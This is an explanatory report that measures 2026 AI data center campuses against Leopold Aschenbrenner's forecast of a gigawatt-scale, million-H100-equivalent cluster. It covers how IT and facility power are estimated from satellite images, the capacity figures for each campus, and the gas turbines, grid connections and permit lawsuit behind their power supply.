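# Gigawatt AI data centers measured against Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast

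## What Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026 and how a data center is measured against it

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are sites, often with several buildings, that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Electricity largely determines how big a site can be, so people usually state its size in megawatts (MW) or, for the largest, gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

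In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting AI far more capable than people by the end of the decade. He forecast the hardware this would take in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Its central table covers the world's largest training cluster, a set of chips networked to train one model together. He counted chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip at the time, that would match them.

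| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | Chips (H100e) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | starting point | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW |
| ~2024 | 10× | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW |
| ~2026 | 100× | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW |
| ~2028 | 1,000× | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW |
| ~2030 | 10,000× | ~100 million | over $1 trillion | ~100 GW |

Each row is a waypoint on one curve, and the waypoint for 2026 has now come due.

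### Where the million chips and the gigawatt come from

The curve starts with GPT-4, the OpenAI model that finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts put its cluster at about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An H100 does two to three times the work of an A100, so the cluster was equivalent to between 8,000 and 12,500 H100s (H100e). Aschenbrenner wrote 10,000. He then extended a trend from earlier in the series, in which the computing power used in training grows by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. One OOM is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. At that pace the largest cluster doubles every 7.2 months and grows a hundredfold in four years.

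Aschenbrenner wrote only "~2026", but four years from his starting point of August 2022 is August 2026. The month matters because the forecast curve keeps rising, reaching between 1.4 and 1.5 million H100e by early December 2026.

Aschenbrenner reached the $500 million starting cost in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years costs between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and the chips make up about half the price of a cluster. A hundred times $500 million would be $50 billion at constant prices. He expected computing per dollar to improve by about 35% a year, which over four years would reduce that to about $15 billion. Both figures fit "tens of billions".

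The power column is less reliable. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Aschenbrenner cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis of about 1,400 watts for the chip plus its share of cooling, networking and storage. Noting that later chips would do somewhat more per watt, he used a round 1 kilowatt per H100e. At 1,400 watts each, a million H100s would need 1.4 GW.

The SemiAnalysis figure also covers less than he thought, because it leaves out cooling. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, reached 1,389 watts per chip by adding up the power for servers, storage and network switches. In their worked example, the whole site needs 1.25 times the power of the computing equipment. At that ratio, a million H100s would need about 1.7 GW.

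A site built in 2026 holds newer chips, but 1 kilowatt per H100e is still close to the figure for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Data for March 2026 from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI data centers, imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e there for the computing hardware and 1.1 with cooling and other overhead. The ratio depends heavily on which chips a site uses. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs the company's own designs, needs about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e before cooling, based on Epoch AI's totals. A site can therefore reach a gigawatt without reaching a million H100e, or the reverse.

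Aschenbrenner intended very little precision. He labeled the table "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations" and wrote that if the 2030 cluster turned out half an order of magnitude larger for the same money, that would be "very much within error bars". He gave no such range for 2026. If the same margin applies there in both directions, anything from about 320,000 to 3.2 million H100e in August 2026 would match the forecast. That range is equivalent to being up to a year early or late.

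Aschenbrenner's table covers the largest training cluster, and a second table in the chapter covers the whole industry. The second table puts total investment at about $500 billion a year around 2026, with chip shipments equivalent to tens of millions of H100s. He expected total investment to double each year while the largest training cluster roughly tripled. A company's largest training clusters could already be much smaller than its whole fleet in 2024. Meta had bought 350,000 H100s, but only about 45,000 were in its largest training clusters, and most of the others were for inference (running finished models for users).

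Epoch AI uses "campus" to mean one or more buildings, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometers apart, with a common owner of the hardware or operator of the facility. The buildings may or may not share a network. Aschenbrenner did not clearly distinguish a campus from a cluster. As evidence that clusters of the 2026 size were on the way, he mentioned that Amazon had bought a 1 GW data center campus, but the purchase doesn't show whether the chips there would ever train one model.

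### Which gigawatt

Two sites described as "one gigawatt" can differ by 40% in how much computing hardware they hold, depending on whether the figure refers to IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity that the servers, network equipment and storage need. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and lighting. The site's peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power.

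Operators more often publish an ordinary PUE, which is calculated from the energy a site used over some period. It tends to be lower than peak PUE, because a site must have enough cooling for its hottest days but seldom needs all of it. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence about the particular site.

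Aschenbrenner counted cooling in his watts per chip, so his gigawatt is a gigawatt of facility power. Not all published rankings use that measure. When Epoch AI opened its database with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it gave facility power and expected five campuses to cross 1 GW during 2026. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks campuses by IT power. A campus with exactly 1 GW of facility power has only 714 to 833 MW of IT power under the two standard assumptions, so it can reach a gigawatt of facility power months before it reaches a gigawatt of IT power.

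The largest numbers in the news are usually announcements of end-state capacity, the power a site should have when fully built, or of the amount a developer has asked a utility to supply. At the Amazon campus, for example, Patel and colleagues expected only the first building, with 48 MW, to open in the near term, and thought the promised 1,000 MW would take many years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit to 28% of the 1,066 GW that data center projects in the United States have requested, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026).

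Installed capacity is what the equipment on the ground can support today, and a site seldom draws all of it. Servers sit idle or go down for maintenance, and designers build in spare capacity so that one failure does not stop the site. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity for the data centers it tracks. Consumption is a smaller share of the grid connection's capacity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that share at around 50% for data centers of all kinds in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, but warn that good records do not exist. In their central scenario, AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability in training but only 20% in inference by 2030, so two campuses with identical hardware could use very different amounts of electricity.

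Installed capacity is the right quantity to compare with the forecast, because Aschenbrenner multiplied a number of chips by the power each would need and made no allowance for idle time.

Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e value by dividing its maximum 8-bit arithmetic rate, as listed on its data sheet, by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second. As far as Epoch AI knows, most leading training runs use this low-precision 8-bit format. Chips in a real training run fall well short of the listed maximum, and the data sheet doesn't show how well the network between them performs.

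### Estimating a site from above

Few companies publish the capacity of a site in any detail, so outsiders have to infer it. Modern AI chips produce so much heat in so little space that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans. They then apply a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, that predicts how much heat such a unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

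IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the coolers also remove, so cooling capacity is somewhat larger than IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter-wide fans. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

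Permits are the second main source. Backup diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes a plan of the whole site. Operators often install enough backup for the full load, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites, so generators are a weaker clue to a site's total power than they used to be.

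Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. Analysts can then multiply that number by the server power per chip, add 14% for other computing equipment, and get IT power without looking at the cooling at all. Epoch AI trusts this method more but can use it less often. Usually the calculation has to run the other way, from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

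H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The two overheads cover the rest of each server and the equipment around it. The analysts infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. An H100e figure may therefore depend on two estimates, one of megawatts based on the fans and one of chips based on those megawatts.

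Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. When the analysts had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. Those checks are less reassuring than they seem, because the analysts had tuned the model partly on the same reference data and had a true cooling capacity to test against in only two cases.

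The method also failed at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they show no obvious cooling fans from above. Confidence is higher where more than one kind of evidence is available. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

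For the record-holding sites, which are the most closely studied, the organization expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure four times out of five, and its opening dates to be within three months. On Aschenbrenner's curve, a factor of 1.3 equals a little under three months of growth, and the factor of 1.4 for power equals about three and a half. These estimates are precise enough to distinguish a cluster that opened on time from one that opened a year late, but not one that opened in August from one that opened in October.

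Suppose Epoch AI lists a site at 1,000 MW of IT power. The true figure is probably between about 710 and 1,400 MW. At 1,000 MW, facility power is 1,200 MW if a hyperscaler runs the site and 1,400 MW if another company does. The capital cost is $38 billion at Epoch AI's current rate, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At the rate Epoch AI used in 2025, it would be $44 billion. The $38 billion works out to $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power for the hyperscaler and $27 billion for the other company, and Epoch AI gives $30 billion as typical.

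These costs are for a site that gets all its electricity from the grid, so a company that builds its own power plant will probably pay more. Epoch AI's model of running costs for a hyperscaler's site of this size assumes 71% utilization and an average PUE of 1.14. This implies an average draw of about 810 MW, a third below the 1,200 MW of facility power.

At the same rate, and with Abilene's 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, the 2026 waypoint of a million H100e would cost about $31 billion. That is roughly double what Aschenbrenner's 35% a year implies, but still within his "tens of billions".

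## How large the campuses have become

By late November 2026, three campuses had more than a gigawatt of facility power: Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee; Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana; and OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. Colossus 2 and Abilene also held more than a million H100 equivalents, so both had reached the 2026 waypoint for power and computing capacity. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta were a little over three quarters of the way to it. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana had no AI chips running.

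The IT power and H100e figures below for the five largest sites are Epoch AI's for late November. Facility power is based on an assumed peak PUE of 1.4 for SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and 1.2 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. For Abilene, facility power is the total for eight buildings at 147 MW each.

| Campus | Date | IT power | Facility power | H100e | Share of waypoint (power / chips) | IT kilowatts per H100e |
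|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nov 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | 1,475,000 | 174% / 148% | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle | Nov 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 818,000 | 124% / 82% | 1.27 |
| Abilene | Nov 2026 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | 1,019,000 | 118% / 102% | 0.81 |
| Prometheus | Nov 2026 | 676 MW | 811 MW | 770,000 | 81% / 77% | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Nov 2026 | 636 MW | 763 MW | 769,000 | 76% / 77% | 0.83 |
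| Fairwater Wisconsin | Jun 2026 | ~370 MW | ~450 MW | ~450,000 | 45% / 45% | assumed as Atlanta |
| Colossus 1 | Jun 2026 | 340 MW | 476 MW | 276,000 | 48% / 28% | 1.23 |
| Hyperion | Nov 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Only some of these results would hold if the estimates were far off. Colossus 2 would still have 1.13 million H100e if its true computing capacity were lower by Epoch AI's full factor of 1.3. Abilene's estimate is so close that the true figure could be above or below a million. At the low end of its power range, New Carlisle would have about 890 MW of facility power, which is below a gigawatt.

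A larger campus could also exist that nobody has counted. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. But it looks for the largest sites first, so most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites.

At Epoch AI's standard rate per gigawatt, the five largest campuses cost between $24 billion and $47 billion each, in line with the forecast.

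### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis

Colossus 1 is a converted Electrolux building. Musk's company, then still called xAI, started work on it in April 2024 and had 100,000 H100s running by the start of September, with 139 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. xAI's *Our gigafactory* says construction took four months and doubling to 200,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) took 92 days. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000. xAI may have timed only the installation.

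In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which brought the site to 340 MW and 276,000 H100e. Capacity dipped that autumn while xAI replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and the site has not grown since. Anthropic, which now rents all of it, says the site has more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Work on Colossus 2 began in February 2025. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, and SpaceX described the campus's growth in the filing for its stock market listing. The first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, from the Blackwell generation, and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats that as server power, adds the usual 14% for other computing equipment, and gets 239 MW of IT power in October 2025.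 A second cluster of 110,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell version, brought the total to 490 MW by April 2026.

The filing described another 220,000 or more GB300s as the next phase of expansion. Epoch AI concluded that they were in place by mid-June from the site's cooling, which could support about 850 MW of IT power, and its electricity supply of about 900 MW. The additional chips brought its estimate for the site to 946 MW and 1.11 million H100e. On these estimates, Colossus 2 passed a million H100e two months ahead of Aschenbrenner's curve, but Epoch AI's dates could be off by more than that.

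Musk had announced a gigawatt of capacity at Colossus 2 much earlier, in January 2026. Epoch AI's analysts responded with a satellite image and estimated that the site had cooling for only 350 MW, as 3DTested reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch's timeline now lists 239 MW of IT power for that month, or about 335 MW of facility power, which is a third of Musk's figure.

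Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on November 6, behind New Carlisle, but listed it at 1,246 MW by the end of the month. The lower figure is the June estimate carried forward, with two buildings running. The database's change log, *AI data centers updates*, shows no increase through November 6, so the analysts must have raised the figure after that date.

The November figure is probably higher because Epoch AI has started to count half of the third building as operational, ahead of schedule. Epoch AI had expected that building to add 585 MW and 712,000 H100e in February 2027, and the November revision added about half of each, 300 MW and 363,000 H100e. The table uses the newer figure because it is the better one to compare with the forecast.

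In September 2026, SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, which would bring its total in operation to nearly 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). If the new chips are GB300s, the November increase corresponds to about 144,000 of them, a little over a fifth of the planned addition.

### Project Rainier in New Carlisle

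Project Rainier is Amazon's program to build computing capacity for Anthropic. Amazon began clearing land at its main site, New Carlisle, in February 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists seven buildings running by June 2025 with 398 MW of IT power, eleven by December with 626 MW, sixteen by March 2026 with 910 MW, and eighteen by October 2026 with 1,037 MW. Amazon's announcements implied faster progress. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, when by Epoch AI's count seven of about thirty planned buildings were running.

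Epoch AI's opening dates for New Carlisle are less certain than those for Memphis because its analysts can't count cooling equipment from above and rely on roofs and generators instead. They normally assume that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if power or cooling equipment is still missing. In the latest satellite image, from June 3, 2026, Buildings 17 and 18 had roofs, but workers were still installing the equipment around them. The analysts therefore allowed four extra months and estimated that the buildings would start running on October 19. New Carlisle's first gigawatt of IT power depends on this rule-of-thumb estimate.

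Other trackers disagree about the ranking too. Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first campus to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026* in the newsletter datacenterrichness.

New Carlisle is also the clearest case of a campus that passes the power test but fails the chip test. It has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In October 2025, the head of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, said that about 500,000 Trainium2s were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's figures for that month work out to about 0.6 H100e and 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per chip. A GB300 at Colossus 2 provides about 2.5 H100e for a little over 2 kilowatts. Amazon therefore needs roughly four Trainium2s to match one GB300, and the four use about 50% more power.

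If New Carlisle used 0.84 kilowatts per H100e, as Colossus 2 does, its 1,037 MW would support about 1.23 million H100e. The difference in efficiency may already be shrinking. Buildings 17 and 18 added 132,000 H100e for 127 MW, or 0.96 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 1.33 in the first sixteen buildings. That suggests a newer chip, although Epoch AI names only Trainium2 as the hardware there now.

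Ranking campuses by facility power instead of IT power can also change the order. In early November, Epoch AI had New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 by IT power, but Colossus 2 already led by facility power, with about 1,320 MW to New Carlisle's 1,240 MW, because its assumed peak PUE was higher.

### Prometheus, Fairwater, Hyperion and Abilene

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, began in 2017 as a conventional data center, and Meta repurposed it in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Its mix of old and new buildings makes it hard to measure. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five of Meta's older "production" data centers and a tent building from its count in April 2026, after an industry expert said the production buildings were not the ones Meta had retrofitted.

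Epoch AI's estimates for Prometheus kept changing after that, so its row is less certain than the rows above it. In June Epoch AI put the site at 760,000 H100e and expected it to reach a million by October. In early November the site was missing from Epoch AI's top five, which means its estimate had fallen below 637,000. By the end of the month the estimate was back up to 770,000.

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for its largest AI sites. The developer QTS built the one in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta, with Microsoft as a tenant, according to D-C Radar's *Every data center we're tracking*. It opened in October 2025 with 370,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which made it the most powerful campus in the world for about ten weeks. Its computing capacity has roughly doubled since.

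The first phase of the Wisconsin site opened in April 2026 with about 450,000 H100e. Epoch AI's June data include no power figure for the site, so the table's estimate uses Atlanta's kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI expected the next phase to double the site's computing capacity in February 2027.

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is still under construction. Epoch AI expects the first computing capacity there in January 2028, so it does not count toward the forecast's 2026 milestone.

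OpenAI's Abilene campus has grown fastest over the past few months. Oracle, which owns the chips, had about 200 MW of IT power running there in April 2026 and 824 MW by November 1. About three quarters of the site's computing capacity comes from 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips (the GPU in a GB300), which is why Abilene reaches a million H100e with less power than New Carlisle.

### When the gigawatts arrived

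In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month each of five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. The dates below come from applying the same peak PUEs to Epoch's later timelines.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Reached 1 GW of facility power | Reached 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 | November 2026 |
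| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not yet | Not yet |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | Not yet |

The three campuses that reached a gigawatt did so two to four months late. The true delay at Colossus 2 could be shorter, because Epoch AI records capacity in steps. The site had about 690 MW of facility power in early April and 1,320 MW in mid-June, so it crossed a gigawatt between those dates. xAI had planned to reach a gigawatt within 12 months of starting construction. It took at most 15.5 months, compared with about 25 at New Carlisle.

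In April 2026, Oracle implied in a post that only two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running. Epoch AI then pushed back its estimate for the last two buildings, which take the site over a gigawatt, from July to November.

Construction delays explain only part of the shortfall at Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta. The forecast for Prometheus was made before the recount that excluded the older buildings. For Atlanta, Epoch AI's June data include no expansion after the summer of 2026, so the site may be smaller than the analysts thought. Even at a peak PUE of 1.4, Atlanta would have only 890 MW.

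Other dates have also moved. The first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin opened about a month late, and Epoch AI has moved its completion estimate for the whole site from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have about 990,000 H100e by mid-November, but at the end of November the campus was not among the five largest.

Epoch AI's forecast of computing capacity was more accurate. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and the site had 1.475 million at the end of November.

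### Computing capacity has grown faster than power

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single campus doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, or grew 3.3 times a year. It fitted a line to ten record-setting observations. Aschenbrenner's curve doubles every 7.2 months.

The match is closer than the data can support. Epoch AI reran the fit 1,000 times with random errors in the sizes and dates, and the results mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times growth a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months. Two of the records also belong to Prometheus, whose estimates have since changed so much. But the line has held up on new data. Extended to late November 2026, it gives about 1.4 million H100e, and Colossus 2 is within a few percent of that.

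Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single campus has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. The difference comes from more efficient chips. If computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, each megawatt must support about 43% more computing every year. That is close to the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at roughly 40%.

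Colossus 1 in Memphis opened with 1.39 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, while Colossus 2, also in Memphis, now has 0.84. Between September 2024 and November 2026, the company's largest campus grew almost fifteenfold in computing capacity and ninefold in power.

Aschenbrenner's table has no such gap because it uses 1 kilowatt per H100e in every row. The first H100s in Memphis needed about 1.9 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overhead. Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 kilowatts of facility power per H100e. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, new campuses will drop below Aschenbrenner's figure during 2027.

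## How the campuses are powered: gas, the grid and nuclear contracts

Natural gas and the grid power the large AI campuses running in 2026. Technology companies have also signed contracts for several gigawatts of nuclear power, but most of that electricity either comes from reactors that were already running or won't arrive until the 2030s.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that power would probably be the tightest constraint on supply, and already was for clusters of the size he forecast for 2026. The grid had little spare capacity, and long-term contracts tied up most existing capacity. A new gigawatt-class nuclear plant would take a decade to build. He thought the United States could get around the shortage with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania alone produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate just under 150 GW. Building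 the turbines would be harder. He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost $100 billion. A combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to make more electricity, would take about two years to build, and simpler generators would take less time.

### Portable turbines for Colossus 2

Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, is the clearest example of a company bypassing the grid. According to Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines. They supply behind-the-meter power, which is electricity that a site generates for its own use without sending it through the public grid. The turbines stand on a former Duke Energy site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to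 get faster approval.

Satellite images from early September 2025 show several turbines in place but not fully connected. By mid-October they looked connected, in time for the first cluster of chips. By July 2026, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The plant then had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, about a third more than the campus's full facility load of about 1,320 MW.

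An AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to an estimate from the energy-data firm Cleanview that Gaffney cites. At that rate, a one-year delay to a gigawatt data center costs $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. Utilities work on a much slower schedule than AI companies. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that serves the Memphis region, plans to bring a new 1.5 GW gas plant online by 2032, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*.

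Southaven supports Aschenbrenner's view that fuel would not be the problem. By his figures, 1,775 MW of generators running nonstop would burn a little over 1% of the gas from the two shale fields. The difficulties have been getting permits and permanent turbines.

### The permit dispute

In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines would not need air permits. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months.

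The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed and sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens go to court over violations. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the complaint describes at least 27 turbines, totaling at least 495 MW, that the company installed between August and December 2025. The NAACP says they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

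The penalties alone would probably not change the company's plans, though an order to shut down the turbines would harm it far more. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, a full year of maximum penalties would cost about $1.2 billion. At Cleanview's rate, 495 MW of computing would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion over the same year.

xAI's defense was that it had relied on the state regulator's advice. It also argued that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, because only the government may enforce federal law.

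In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case against xAI, as ABC News reported in *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). Its main practical argument was national security. Cameron Stanley, a Defense Department official, called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's AI model, "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran.

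Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but not end it. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) quotes her view that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. Federal or state officials can block such a suit only by bringing their own enforcement case and pursuing it diligently, and the Environmental Protection Agency has not brought one. Brown considered the national security argument irrelevant to the request to dismiss. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four days after the ruling, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection.

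On October 30, Brown also denied the company's own request to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines do not qualify for the mobile-source exemption and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court. She also confirmed that the NAACP has the right to sue under the statute, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. The ruling removes one of the company's main defenses but does not decide whether the company broke the law. In late October, the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines before trial, was still pending.

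In July 2026 the company and the state regulator agreed on an order to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). The regulator let some of them run for five months beyond the original 12 because the permanent turbines were late. By the end of August the company said it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). That would leave 58 of the 69 that regulators had counted.

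### Batteries and the connection to TVA

The permanent plant will be smaller than the temporary one. Mississippi has upheld an air permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). By late November the campus had about 1.74 GW of facility power. Without the temporary turbines, it will need more than 500 MW from other sources to run at full capacity.

In August the company asked TVA to supply the campus directly, as Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. TVA's board approved a request for "more than 100 megawatts" on August 20 but did not disclose the total. The company agreed to build the transmission lines and transformers itself.

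On November 29, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was connecting to TVA at 500 kilovolts and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA confirmed the connection in a post that welcomed SpaceX and mentioned large-scale battery storage on the site but gave no megawatt figure. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) repeats the near-gigawatt figure but attributes it to Musk. Neither TVA nor SpaceX had answered the outlet's questions about peak load by December 1. TVA said the connection should not affect Memphis electricity rates, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*.

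A 500-kilovolt line can carry a gigawatt, so Musk's figure is plausible. But when he announced a gigawatt in January, the site had about a third of that.

The amount of power TVA supplies affects whether the campus will have enough after July 2027. With 1.2 GW of permanent turbines and only 100 MW from TVA, it would have about 1.3 GW, plus whatever part it gets of the city utility's supply to both Memphis campuses, which totals less than 160 MW. That would not be enough for the hardware already there. With almost a gigawatt from TVA, the campus would have about 2.2 GW, just enough for the roughly 2.1 GW of facility power that Epoch AI expects it to need once the third building is complete.

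Batteries cannot replace this supply, but a large one can absorb quick swings in an AI data center's power draw before they reach the grid or the turbines. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, in a satellite image from July. By November xAI was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. That much storage could run the campus at full facility power for about three and a half hours.

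### Gas plants in Ohio and Louisiana

Meta has also turned to gas, with permits from the start. In central Ohio, where Prometheus stands, the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center requests in 2023 because its transmission lines were running out of capacity. The pipeline company Williams built an off-grid 200 MW plant for Meta, Socrates South, which combines small turbines with piston engines. The plant took 17 months from filing to operation, consistent with Aschenbrenner's expectation that simple generators would take less than two years.

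Socrates South can cover about a quarter of the 811 MW of facility power at Prometheus. Williams planned a second plant of the same size, Socrates North, and the two together could cover about half. Williams announced the pair in 2025 at about $1.6 billion, including pipelines. That is about $4 billion per gigawatt, compared with Aschenbrenner's estimate of $1 billion per gigawatt.

Meta is relying on the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, to power Hyperion. In late 2024, Entergy applied to build three combined-cycle plants totaling 2,262 MW, at a cost of about $3.2 billion, or $1.4 billion per gigawatt. State regulators approved them in August 2025. Entergy planned to finish two in late 2028 and the third in 2029, so the first power would come about four years after the application.

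In March 2026, Meta and Entergy announced an agreement for seven more gas plants totaling about 5.2 GW, which would bring the total to ten plants and about 7.5 GW. Regulators had to approve the additional plants separately.

Meta pays for the first three plants through a 15-year contract, but gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. Consumer groups objected that other customers might have to pay the remaining costs if Meta leaves when the contract ends. Those customers also share the cost of a transmission line, which is about $550 million. For the seven newer plants, Meta said it would pay the full cost of its service.

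Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first computing capacity in January 2028, almost a year before the first of these plants is due. Unless one of those dates changes, the campus will initially run on electricity from Entergy's existing system.

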